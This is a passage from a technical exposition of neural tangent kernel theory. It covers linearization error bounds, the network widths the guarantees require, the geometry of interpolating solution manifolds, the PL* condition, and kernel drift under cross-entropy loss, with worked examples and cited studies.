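The linearization error stays bounded however long training runs, because the error in the kernel acts on a residual that decays exponentially. Suppose the kernel never moves by more than δ from its initial value. The gap between the true and linearized residuals then grows at a rate of at most δ‖r(t)‖, because the constant part of the kernel can only shrink the gap. The residual decays at least as fast as exp(−λ_min t/3), so the total gap is at most 3δ‖r(0)‖/λ_min.

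The proof needs a width at least proportional to 1/λ_min⁴, so an eigenvalue ten times smaller requires 10,000 times the width. Part of this requirement is avoidable, because the proof bounds the speed of the weights by a constant times ‖r‖ instead of by √(rᵀKr). Its bound on the path length is therefore proportional to 1/λ_min, whereas the calculation above gives 1/√λ_min.

Lee and colleagues also tested the approximation in 2019, at widths far below those the theorem covers. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. Individual outputs, individual weights and the loss all followed the linearized predictions closely. The empirical kernel at initialization gave more accurate predictions than the infinite-width kernel. In another experiment, they trained 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128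 examples. The average output and its spread across the networks matched the theory throughout training.

The largest test used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images using momentum and batches of eight. The network and its linearization again had similar outputs, losses and accuracies.

The most relevant measurement for late training is the change in the kernel itself. After 131,072 steps of gradient descent on 128 handwritten digits, the kernel of a ReLU network with three hidden layers had changed by an amount that shrank with width m nearly as fast as 1/m, whereas the proof guarantees only 1/√m. These results support claim A, but Lee and colleagues used learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow, and most of the data sets were tiny. They found that the error grew with the number of examples and shrank with width.

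### How many parameters the guarantees need

The first proofs of this kind required enormous networks. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, describe how the requirement fell from a width of order n⁶/λ_min⁴, in a 2018 theorem for two-layer networks, to a parameter count of order n² in later theorems. *Deep learning* gives a version of the n² result for two-layer networks with random Gaussian inputs and the usual output scale. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion parameters, ignoring constant factors.

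The theorem in *Deep learning* requires a larger width for new inputs. It guarantees that the gap between the trained network and its linearization vanishes there only if the width is also much larger than n⁵/d⁴, where d is the number of input coordinates. With n = 50,000 examples and d = 3,000 coordinates, n⁵/d⁴ is about 4 billion hidden units.

The linearized model can fit any labels with far fewer parameters. For two-layer networks and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Montanari and Zhong proved that the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel stays away from zero once the number of parameters exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with 20 input coordinates, the kernel became invertible abruptly when the parameters began to outnumber the examples. So between roughly n and n² parameters, the linearized model can fit any labels, but the theorem does not show that a network with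 the usual output scale follows the linearized model. Montanari and Zhong think the n² requirement is probably an artefact of the proof.

Recent work has made these theorems more general and more reliable, but they still require very wide networks. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses a bound for ReLU networks that holds throughout training for all inputs in a bounded region. That bound also depends on the smallest eigenvalue. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of lazy training for two-layer networks. In its small tanh examples, the condition that limits the kernel's drift requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons. The paper also reduces the width required by one step of the proof by a factor of 36 to 121, but the width required by the whole theorem remains far from practical.

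### A bound that grows with time

The width requirement can be avoided by multiplying the model's output by a large constant α, as Chizat and colleagues do. They train αh, where h is any smooth model, and divide the loss by α² so that training runs at the same speed for every α. The initial output must be zero, which is commonly achieved by pairing every hidden unit with another that has the same incoming weights and the opposite output sign. With this initialization and a large enough α, the theorem in *Deep learning* holds with only slightly more parameters than examples.

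How large must α be? Chizat and colleagues proved that, for squared loss, the gap between the true and linearized outputs at time T is at most of order T²/α. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, reduced this to T/α. If Λ bounds the rate at which the derivative of h changes, and R0 is the initial loss, the gap at time T is at most

6 Λ R0 T/α.

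The bound holds as long as T is at most α²ρ²/R0, where ρ is the radius of the ball in which Λ applies. It makes no assumption about the eigenvalues of the kernel, which is unusual, and the proof shows how it manages without one:

1. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared speed of the weights. The loss can fall by at most R0, which limits the total squared speed, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the distance to √(T R0)/α.
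2. The Jacobian of h therefore changes by at most b = Λ√(T R0)/α.
3. A change of size b in the Jacobian alters an eigenvalue λ of the kernel by roughly 2b√λ. The decay factor exp(−λT) then changes by about 2b√λ T exp(−λT), which is less than b√T whatever λ is. Along fast directions the residual has already gone, and along slow ones the kernel has had little effect so far.
4. Multiplying b√T by the size of the initial residual gives something proportional to T/α.

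Step 3 assumes the kernel has its final value from the start. The full proof has to account for the kernel's drift during training, which takes most of the work.

The usual scaling of wide networks is the special case α = √m. This is exact in the two-factor model, where dividing every weight by √m gives √m Σ ũ_i ṽ_i, so α = √m and Λ = 1. The guaranteed error is then of order T/√m.

### Why the bound cannot be better in general

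Boix-Adserà and Littwin also proved that nobody can improve on T/α, apart from the constant, without further assumptions. Their counterexample has a single parameter:

h(w) = aw + ½bw², starting from w = 0, with a = 1/√T.

The kernel is the squared slope, (a + bw)², which equals a² + 2bh. So it rises in step with the output, and nothing cancels the change. Take T = 100, which makes a = 0.1, and let b = 1 and the target be 1. Suppose also that the model's output at some new input is 0.1αw, which is exactly linear in w. The equations have a closed solution:

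| Output scale α | T/α | Training output at t = 100 | Output at the new input after training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.864 | 0.732 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.659 | 0.954 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.635 | 0.995 |
| Linearized model | – | 0.632 | 1 |

The error in the training output is about 0.27 T/α when T/α is small, and it disappears because both models eventually reach the target of 1. The error at the new input is permanent because the two models stop at different values of w. Agreement on the training data at the end of training is therefore not evidence that the linearization was accurate during training.

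Boix-Adserà and Littwin choose a new slope a for each T, so the example shows that a model with a small enough kernel eigenvalue, here 1/T, can have an error this large while fitting its target. It does not show that the error of one fixed model grows without limit.

The theorem covers squared loss, gradient flow and twice-differentiable models, so it leaves out ReLU networks and the large steps common in practice.

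### Slow directions are the expensive ones

The components of the error with small eigenvalues shrink slowly, and a change in J can alter those eigenvalues by a larger fraction. If J changes by 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 stays between 0.98 and 1.02, but an eigenvalue of 0.001 can end up anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.0017, so the rate at which its component shrinks can halve or nearly double.

If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.001, reducing the slowest component of the residual to 1% of its initial size takes T = ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600. The T/√m bound then guarantees accuracy only if the width m is far above T², or about 2 × 10⁷. With the constant 6 included, Λ = 1, an initial residual of length 1 and a target error of 0.01, the width has to be about 2 × 10¹². The older T² bound needs m far above T⁴, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁴.

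These are worst-case numbers, and an actual network may do much better. In the two-factor model, the kernel depends only on the current output, so it stops changing when the output does, however long training lasts. The kernels that Lee and colleagues measured had changed far less after 131,072 steps than the worst case allows. The one-parameter example does badly because all of its curvature pushes the kernel in the same direction. A wide network with random signs has no obvious reason to behave that way.

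The infinite-time results replace T with a condition on the smallest eigenvalue, and the widths they require are similar or larger. With λ0 = 0.001, a residual of length 1 and a Jacobian that changes at rate 1/√m, the condition in *Deep learning* requires a width above 1.6 × 10⁷. This is close to the width from the time-dependent bound because the time needed to fit the data is proportional to 1/λ0. But this width only ensures that training converges. The accompanying bound on the gap at new inputs contains a factor of λ0^(−5/2), and under the same assumptions it falls below 1 only at widths around 3 × 10¹⁹. The infinite-time theorem of Chizat and colleagues requires an α of order λ0^(−3/2). With the theorem's constant, α is about a million here, which corresponds to a width of about 10¹².

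For runs that stop early, the time-dependent bound is much more useful. At T = 100 it requires a width well above 10,000, however small the smallest eigenvalue is. Chizat and colleagues defend their own T² bound similarly, arguing that on large or badly conditioned problems, people usually stop training long before convergence.

Experiments by Chizat and colleagues show how badly conditioned a real linearized network can be. They trained widened versions of VGG-11 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 10⁷, which made the linearization essentially exact. The two networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on their own training images, against more than 99% for the ordinary versions. These runs used cross-entropy loss, but VGG-11 also stopped at a low training accuracy under squared loss when α was large. The linear problem has an exact solution because there are far more parameters than examples,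 and Chizat and colleagues attribute the networks' failure to reach it to poor conditioning. Claim A held in these runs only in the sense that the approximation lasted, since the networks never fitted the data.

How much small eigenvalues matter depends on how much of the residual lies along their eigenvectors. If the slow component in the earlier example, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, starts at 0.01, the loss is already below 0.0001 at t = 5. The displacement along the slow direction is 0.1 instead of 10. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) uses this idea to derive a convergence bound. It assumes a particular alignment between the residual and the kernel's eigenvectors, motivated by measurements, and a power law for the eigenvalues when it estimates the training time. The resulting bound follows real training curves much more closely than bounds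 based on the smallest eigenvalue alone. It concerns the speed of training more than the accuracy of the linearization, but a residual with little weight along the slow directions also shortens the path the parameters take.

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) bounds the distance between the distribution of a trained shallow network's outputs and its infinite-width limit at any positive training time. The bound is not uniform in time, so it does not establish whether the approximation made at initialization lasts until the training data are fitted.

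### When the kernel cannot fit the data

All the infinite-time results above assume that K is invertible. It is not invertible if there are more training examples than parameters, because K = JJᵀ has rank at most the number of parameters. Training the linearized model then removes only the part of the residual that lies in the range of K.

*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer in which only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input, are trainable. The kernel between two inputs is proportional to the number of hidden units active at both. As long as no unit switches on or off at a training input, training is exactly a least-squares problem, and the residual converges to the part of the initial residual r(0) that lies in the null space of the kernel. If that part is nonzero, some units have to switch to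 fit it, which changes the kernel, so a network that fits all the training data cannot have stayed linear in its parameters.

Chaudhari and Moura also prove that, over a fixed training time, the share of units that switch and the change in the kernel both shrink like 1/√m. The constant in their proof grows with the training time, so the result applies to a long late phase only if the width grows too.

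For general smooth models, Chizat and colleagues proved that if α is large enough and the initial output is zero, gradient flow converges exponentially fast even when the model cannot fit all the data. They assume a strongly convex loss, such as squared loss, and a Jacobian whose rank is constant near θ0. The endpoint is a local minimum, and better solutions may exist farther away. They saw this when they repeated their experiment with the three-unit function using 50 hidden units and a continual supply of fresh examples. Large starting weights led to a higher final loss than small ones. With intermediate starting weights, the loss was still slowly falling when they stopped training.

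## What does the network look like in the neighbourhood of an interpolating solution?

Claim A fails when training carries the weights out of the region where the linearization at initialization is accurate. We can then test claims B and C by expanding the network around θ*, the interpolating solution where training ends. Under squared loss, claim C holds close enough to θ* for a smooth network of any width. Claim B holds within a radius that depends on the network's curvature, which can be large in a small network.

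### Two parts of the loss Hessian

The gradient of the loss L = ½‖r‖² is Jᵀr. Both J and r depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

loss Hessian = JᵀJ + Σ r_i H_i,

where H_i is the model Hessian at the training input x_i. The term JᵀJ contains only first derivatives of the outputs. The sum contains the second derivatives, each multiplied by the residual of its own example.

At an interpolating solution every r_i is zero, so only the JᵀJ term of the loss Hessian remains, whatever the network's width or the size of H_i. For a short step δ away from θ*, the loss is therefore about ½‖Jδ‖², which is claim C. JᵀJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel K = JJᵀ, so the sharpness at a solution (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) equals the largest eigenvalue of the final kernel.

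The network itself may still be strongly curved at θ*. The model Hessians drop out of the loss Hessian only because zero residuals multiply them, so a quadratic loss is no evidence that they are small. They come back as soon as a step changes the outputs:

f(θ* + δ) − f(θ*) = Jδ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

with one entry for each training example. The loss is half the square of this change, so the curvature of the network first affects the loss at third order in δ.

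### How far the linear approximation reaches

Let σ be the smallest singular value of J, so that σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Consider a step of length ρ that is a combination of the training gradients, which are the rows of J. The linear term Jδ then has length at least σρ. The second-order term has length at most ½‖H‖ρ², where ‖H‖ bounds the curvature throughout the ball of radius ρ. (With n examples, ‖H‖ is at most √n times the largest norm of a single model Hessian.) The linear term dominates as long as ρ is well below

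2σ/‖H‖.

At a tenth of this radius, the error is at most a tenth of the linear term. In the earlier example, f(θ) = e^θ with target 20, the first and second derivatives are both 20 at the solution, so the estimated radius is 2. This fits the errors found earlier, which were small at distance 0.1 and large at distance 1.

The value of σ describes the worst direction. Along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue λ, √λ replaces σ. If ‖H‖ = 0.1, the radius is 20 when λ = 1 and 0.2 when λ = 0.0001.

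Most steps are not combinations of the training gradients. With p parameters and n examples, J has n rows and p columns, so at least p − n independent directions satisfy Jδ = 0. In such a direction, the linearization at θ* predicts no change. With one training example, the true change in the output is about ½δᵀHδ and the loss is about (δᵀHδ)²/8, which grows with the fourth power of the step length. Because the linear term is zero, it does not dominate at any radius, and the approximation is accurate in these directions only in the absolute sense that its error is at most ½‖H‖ρ².

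Suppose a step combines both kinds of direction, with length s along the training gradients and length t along directions with Jδ = 0. The linear term is at least σs and the part along the flat directions contributes up to ½‖H‖t², so for the linear term to dominate, t² has to be well below 2σs/‖H‖. With σ = ‖H‖ = 1 and s = 0.01, this means t has to be well below 0.14.

Measurements on image classifiers suggest that the quadratic region can be narrow. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks by gradient descent until the loss stopped falling or fell very slowly. They found that the loss along the gradient direction grew more slowly than a quadratic function, and concluded that the Taylor expansion is accurate only within a very small radius. Their networks were probably oscillating around a minimum by then, so these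 measurements do not show the loss around an exact interpolating solution.

### A hyperbola of solutions

The two-factor model with width 1 is f = uv. With a target of 1, its interpolating solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) uses the same example.

At the solution (1, 1) the gradient of f is (1, 1), so JᵀJ is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are 2, in the direction (1, 1) across the hyperbola, and 0, in the direction (1, −1) along it. The model Hessian has norm 1 and σ is √2, so the radius estimate is 2√2, or about 2.83. A step ε(1, 1) changes the output by 2ε + ε². A step ε(1, −1) changes it by −ε², although the linearization predicts no change.

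| ε | Output change for ε(1, 1) | Linear prediction | Output change for ε(1, −1) | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0201 | 0.02 | −0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The last row lies exactly at the estimated radius, where the second-order change is as large as the linear one.

Moving in a straight line along (1, −1) leaves the set of solutions because that set bends. If u rises to 1.1, v has to fall to 0.909 to keep the output at 1, whereas the straight line gives 0.9. The ratio σ/‖H‖ is also the radius of the circle that best fits the hyperbola at (1, 1), which is 1.41. In general, the solution set can bend no more tightly than a circle of radius σ/‖H‖. The linearization at θ* is accurate over distances that are short compared with this radius.

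The kernel also varies along the hyperbola. At the solution (a, 1/a) it equals a² + 1/a², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). Both points fit the training example exactly, but their linearizations have different features.

### The solution set of a larger network

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that when a smooth network has more parameters p than training examples n, its interpolating solutions, if any exist, generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, called the solution manifold. At each point on it, the loss Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have a solution manifold of dimension 950,000.

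"Generically" means that the result may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. For example, when the model f = uv has a target of 0, its solutions are the two axes, which do not form a smooth surface because they cross at the origin. The gradient (v, u) vanishes at the origin, so K is zero there. With a target of 0.01 instead, the solutions form a hyperbola again, and K is positive at all of them. Cooper's proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that for almost every choice of targets, J has full rank n at every solution.

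The surface curves, so its flat directions turn as one moves along it. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, had to deal with this when they built a method for walking along the solution set of a trained network. They use a loss that compares the outputs of the moved network with those of the original one, so the original network has a residual of exactly zero. Their method repeats three operations:

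1. It takes a small step in a direction where the loss Hessian is nearly zero.
2. It takes a few gradient steps to undo the change in the outputs caused by higher-order terms.
3. It recomputes the Hessian whenever the loss stays above a threshold after those gradient steps, because the old flat directions are then no longer accurate.

The walks can reach networks that solve the task in a different way. Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 units to remember three binary values. The trained networks stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points of their hidden activity. After an undirected walk from one of these networks, the fixed points had disappeared, and the network held each memory as a region in which its activity kept moving. All the networks along the walks had an accuracy above 0.999 on the task. A linearization at one solution therefore cannot describe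 every network on the same connected set.

### Not convex, however close to the solution

Most guarantees for gradient descent rely on convexity, meaning that the loss at any point on a line segment is at most the weighted average of the losses at its ends. A model with fewer parameters than examples usually has isolated minima, and its loss is convex near each of them. Liu and colleagues argue that over-parametrized models generally lack even this local convexity.

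The argument uses the fact that the minima of a convex function within a ball form a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A curved set of solutions does not contain all of these segments. On the hyperbola, the midpoint of the solutions (1, 1) and (2, ½) is (1.5, 0.75), which is not a solution because the output there is 1.125 rather than 1. The same is true however close the two solutions are, since the midpoint of (a, 1/a) and (b, 1/b) has the output (a + b)²/(4ab), which is greater than 1 whenever a and b are different positive numbers.

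Splitting the loss Hessian into JᵀJ and Σ r_i H_i gives the same result and also the size of the effect. The residual is positive on one side of the solution set and negative on the other, so Σ r_i H_i changes sign across the set. JᵀJ cannot offset the negative values in directions where JᵀJ is zero. For f = uv, the eigenvalue of the loss Hessian in the direction (1, −1) is 0.19 at (0.9, 0.9), zero at (1, 1), and −0.21 at (1.1, 1.1). The loss curves downwards in that direction at every point on the diagonal just beyond the hyperbola.

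Liu and colleagues prove the general statement under two conditions: J is not zero at the solution, and at least one model Hessian has rank above 2n. JᵀJ has rank at most n at each of two points on opposite sides of the solution, so a Hessian of rank above 2n must act in some direction that JᵀJ maps to zero at both points. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the statement also holds for f = uv, which has n = 1 and a Hessian of rank only 2.

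Widening the network does not make the loss convex. The Hessian of the two-factor model has rank 2m, so wider versions satisfy the condition for non-convexity more easily. But width does limit how negative the curvature can be. JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is at least −√n ‖r‖ε, where ε bounds the norms of the model Hessians. This bound moves toward zero as the network widens and as training reduces the residual.

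### A condition that replaces convexity

Instead of convexity, Liu and colleagues use the PL* condition, a variant of a condition named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz. It holds in a region if some μ > 0 satisfies

‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

at every point of the region. The gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no bad local minima and no saddle points. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², and hence at least as fast as exp(−μt). The condition does not restrict the shape of the solution set.

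For squared loss, ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr ≥ 2λ_min L, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The PL* condition therefore holds wherever λ_min stays above a positive constant, which Zhao's proof of exponential convergence assumes. For f = uv, the squared gradient is 2(u² + v²)L, so PL* holds with μ = 2 everywhere outside the unit circle. This region includes the whole hyperbola, even though the kernel is unbounded along it.

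The condition fails only near points where J loses rank. Liu and colleagues calculate that losing rank imposes p − n + 1 equations on the parameters, so such points should become rarer as p grows. In the model f = uv, the two equations are u = 0 and v = 0, so J loses rank only at the origin.

In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) measured the ratio of squared gradient to loss in networks of ordinary width. On two classes of MNIST digits, the ratio stayed above a positive value throughout the stable part of training, and the loss fell roughly exponentially. In a network of width 1,024, however, the weights moved far from initialization, the kernel's conditioning worsened and the ratio fell. Halving the step size reduced the final drift of the weights from 1.870 to 0.158, and the ratio recovered. These measurements test the condition around the starting point and along the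 training path, not in a ball around the solution.

In *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, Rebjock and Boumal (2023) proved that a twice-differentiable loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition near a minimum if and only if the minima there form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it. For squared loss at an interpolating solution, it is enough that the rank of J is constant nearby. The kernel K may then have zero eigenvalues, and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue sets the convergence rate. For example, two identical training inputs with the same target give K a zero eigenvalue, but their residuals are always equal, so the residual never has a component along the corresponding eigenvector.

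The assumption about rank can fail. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that, for shallow ReLU networks with slightly more hidden units than the target needs, it fails even locally around every differentiable global minimum. This happens because two hidden units can together do the work of one unit in the target. Both then point in the same direction, and turning them slightly in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged to first order.

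The model f = uv with a target of 0 shows how slow training becomes in such a case. From the starting point (1, 1), gradient flow converges to the origin and the output is 1/(1 + 2t). The output is still about 0.01 at t = 50, whereas a constant kernel of 2 would have made it smaller than 10⁻⁴³. The kernel shrinks in proportion to the output, so it is not fixed at any stage of training. Paths that reach the origin are exceptional. From (1.1, 0.9), the weights converge to (0.63, 0), where the kernel is 0.4 and convergence is exponential.

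### The last stage follows the final kernel

The bound on the path length in the previous section applies from any moment of training. If the eigenvalues of K stay at or above μ after time t₁, the rest of the path is no longer than ‖r(t₁)‖/√μ. As the residual shrinks to zero, so does the remaining distance, while the radius 2σ/‖H‖ around the solution stays the same. The weights therefore end up well inside that radius.

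The argument that kept the kernel steady in a wide network also carries over. Its condition becomes

√n ε ‖r(t₁)‖ < λ/4,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at time t₁ and ε bounds the norms of the model Hessians nearby. In a wide network the condition holds at initialization because ε is small. In a narrow network it holds eventually because ‖r‖ becomes small. It needs only that training converges to an interpolating solution where K has no zero eigenvalue. From then on K barely changes, and

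r(t) ≈ exp(−K*(t − t₁)) r(t₁),

where K* is the final kernel. Under squared loss and gradient flow, the last stage of training thus follows a fixed kernel at any width.

The model f = uv shows this at width 1. Starting from (0.1, 0.1) with a target of 1, both weights grow together, and the kernel is always twice the output:

| Output | Residual | Kernel | Distance still to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
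| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.073 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.98 | 0.0071 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 1.998 | 0.0007 |

The kernel grows a hundredfold, so this run is far from lazy. The initial kernel predicts that the residual will take 230 units of time to shrink from 0.99 to 0.01, but it takes 4.6. The final kernel predicts 2.303 units for the next hundredfold reduction, and the actual time is 2.308.

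Real training takes discrete steps, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved a version for gradient descent. Their theorem allows any starting point, including one late in training. Suppose that the singular values of J lie between α and β in a ball of radius 4‖r‖/α around that point, and that J changes at a bounded rate. With a small enough step size, the loss then falls exponentially to zero, and the path is no longer than 4‖r‖/α. They also proved that no solution in the region is closer to the starting point than ‖r‖/β. Gradient descent therefore stops at most 4β/α times as far from it as the nearest solution.

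The linear approximation describes the residual as a whole better than it describes each component. The kernel still changes slightly, which transfers some of the slow component into the fast directions. The fast components therefore fall to roughly the square of the slow component and then shrink along with it, instead of continuing to shrink at their own rates.

The last stage can also begin very late. If n = 100, ε = 0.1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.001, the condition requires a residual below 0.00025, which is a loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With a smallest eigenvalue of 1, a residual below 0.25 would be enough. Many training runs stop before they reach such a small loss, so a low training loss does not by itself show that the kernel has settled. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the kernel may settle earlier. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites measurements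 from 2020 in which the kernel of real networks changed quickly during the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards.

The final kernel depends on all of the training before it. For f = uv with a target of 1, the start (0.1, 0.1) leads to a final kernel of 2, and the start (2, 0) leads to 4.47. In this small model, we can compute the final kernel in advance because gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. For a general network, we have to train the network to find K*, so the approximation cannot replace training the way the kernel at initialization can for a very wide network.

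The linear approximation also explains only a small part of what the network predicts. Most of the prediction at a new input x is already in place at time t₁, and after that it changes by about the kernel-regression correction given earlier, computed with K* and the errors at t₁. This change is at most ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖r(t₁)‖/√μ, so it is small unless μ is tiny compared with the squared residual.

All of this assumes that the weights stop once they fit the data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that even weak weight decay makes the weights drift slowly along the solution manifold. The kernel can then change again while the training loss stays close to zero.

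## What changes when the loss is cross-entropy and the outputs can grow without limit?

Most of the results so far assume squared loss, under which the weights can converge to an interpolating solution. Most classifiers are instead trained with cross-entropy. With one-hot labels, no finite weights minimize this loss, so the weights never converge, and even a very wide network eventually leaves the region where its linearization at initialization is accurate.

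### Logits, softmax and labels

A classifier with k classes has k outputs z_1, …, z_k, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

If the target probabilities are q_1, …, q_k and the softmax probabilities are p_1, …, p_k, the cross-entropy loss on one example is −Σ q_j ln p_j. A one-hot target gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others, so the loss is −ln p for the correct class. Exponentials are positive, so softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The loss approaches zero only as the correct logit grows without limit relative to all the others.

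With two classes, one logit f is enough. The other stays at 0, and the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The derivative of the loss with respect to f is p − q, which takes the place of the residual. The derivation of dr/dt = −Kr from the first section now gives

df/dt = −K (p − q).

This equation is nonlinear even if K is constant, because p is a nonlinear function of f. For one training example of class 1, with a constant kernel value of 1 and f = 0 at t = 0, the equation becomes df/dt = 1/(1 + e^f), and its solution satisfies f + e^f = t + 1. The last column of the table shows the result for a target probability of 0.95 instead of 1.

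| Time t | Output, target 1 | Loss, target 1 | Output, target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 2.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 2.94 |

With a target of 1, the output grows like log t without limit. A kernel value of 1 means the output's gradient has length 1, so the weights travel as far as the output rises, which is 9.2 by t = 10,000. Under squared loss with a target output of 1, the total distance would be 1. Under cross-entropy, 1 − p shrinks only like 1/t, so the total distance is infinite.

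Lowering the target from 1 to 0.95 is an example of label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. The loss is then smallest at p = 0.95, where f = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

### The kernel drifts at every finite width

The two-factor model shows what the endless growth does to the kernel. The earlier formula K² = K0² + 4(f² − f0²)/m holds for any loss, because the derivative of the loss cancels when we divide dK/dt by df/dt. With an initial output of 0 and an initial kernel of 2,

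K = 2 √(1 + f²/m).

Under squared loss, f stops at the target, and the change in K shrinks as the width grows. Under cross-entropy with a one-hot label, f and K both grow forever at any width, but the growth can take a very long time. K doubles when f reaches √(3m), where m is the width. At width 100, this happens at an output of 17.3, a loss of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a time of about 9 million. At width 10,000, it happens at an output of 173 and a time of about 4 × 10⁷⁴.

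In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) studied fully connected ReLU networks with and without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. They proved that under gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss with one-hot labels, at some time during training, at least one entry of the empirical NTK differs from the corresponding entry of the limiting NTK by λ0/(2n²) or more, a bound that does not depend on the width. Here n is the number of training examples, and λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK on those examples, which they prove is positive when the inputs are distinct.

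They argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every entry on the training examples stays within λ0/(2n²) of the limiting NTK forever. There are n² entries, so the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical NTK can fall by at most λ0/2, and it stays at or above λ0/2.
2. Let u be the vector of gaps between the predicted probabilities and the labels. The loss then falls at a rate of at least (λ0/2)‖u‖².
3. If the loss levelled off above zero, ‖u‖ would stay away from zero and the loss would keep falling at a steady rate until it became negative, which is impossible. So the loss goes to zero, and the output at every training example goes to plus or minus infinity.
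4. The output is a sum of m products, each of a last-layer weight and the activation of a hidden unit. For the sum to grow without limit, some activation or some last-layer weight must do so too.
5. The kernel of an input with itself is a sum of squares. It includes the square of every activation in the last hidden layer, from the derivatives with respect to the last-layer weights. It also includes 2/m times the square of the last-layer weight of every active unit, from the derivatives with respect to the biases. One of these terms grows without limit, so the kernel does not stay close to the NTK, which contradicts step 1.

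With λ0 = 0.001 and 100 examples, the guaranteed gap is only 5 × 10⁻⁸. The proof also does not show that the kernel goes to infinity, because the kernel could in principle stay bounded if its smallest eigenvalue fell towards zero.

The drift was easy to see in their experiments. They trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six points spaced evenly around a circle, with alternating labels, for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs at all six points kept growing in size, and the kernel kept changing. At initialization, the kernel had become steadily more stable as the width increased from 200 to 1,000 to 2,000, as NTK theory predicts. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5, and the kernel values they tracked at three points also diverged. The kernels of networks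 this narrow would change somewhat under squared loss too, so we can't tell from these runs alone how much of the drift comes from the loss.

### The order of the limits

The divergence theorem is compatible with proofs that wide classifiers stay close to their linearization, because they take the limits in different orders. The linear approximation becomes exact as width grows at a fixed training time, but it fails as training time grows at a fixed width. In the two-factor model, f²/m goes to zero when m grows with f fixed, and to infinity when f grows with m fixed. Under squared loss, the order of the limits does not matter.

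Chizat and colleagues proved the fixed-time result for general smooth losses, using the output scale α in place of the width. The constants in their bound grow exponentially with training time, so the bound is useless for long runs.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019) prove a much better guarantee in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network with the usual 1/√m factor, training only the hidden weights with the two-class cross-entropy loss. They replace the smallest eigenvalue with a margin γ, which measures how widely the infinite-width kernel's features separate the two classes. The margin is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. It can be as small as about 1/√n for random labels, but much larger when the labels depend on the inputs in a simple way.

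Let δ be the allowed probability of failure, and define

λ = 4 (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / γ.

If the width m is at least 4096 λ²/γ⁶, gradient descent with any step size η up to 1 reduces the average loss over the run to ε within about 2λ²/(ηε) steps. During these steps, the weights of each hidden unit move by at most 4λ/(γ√m), so the whole weight vector moves by at most 4λ/γ, which does not depend on m.

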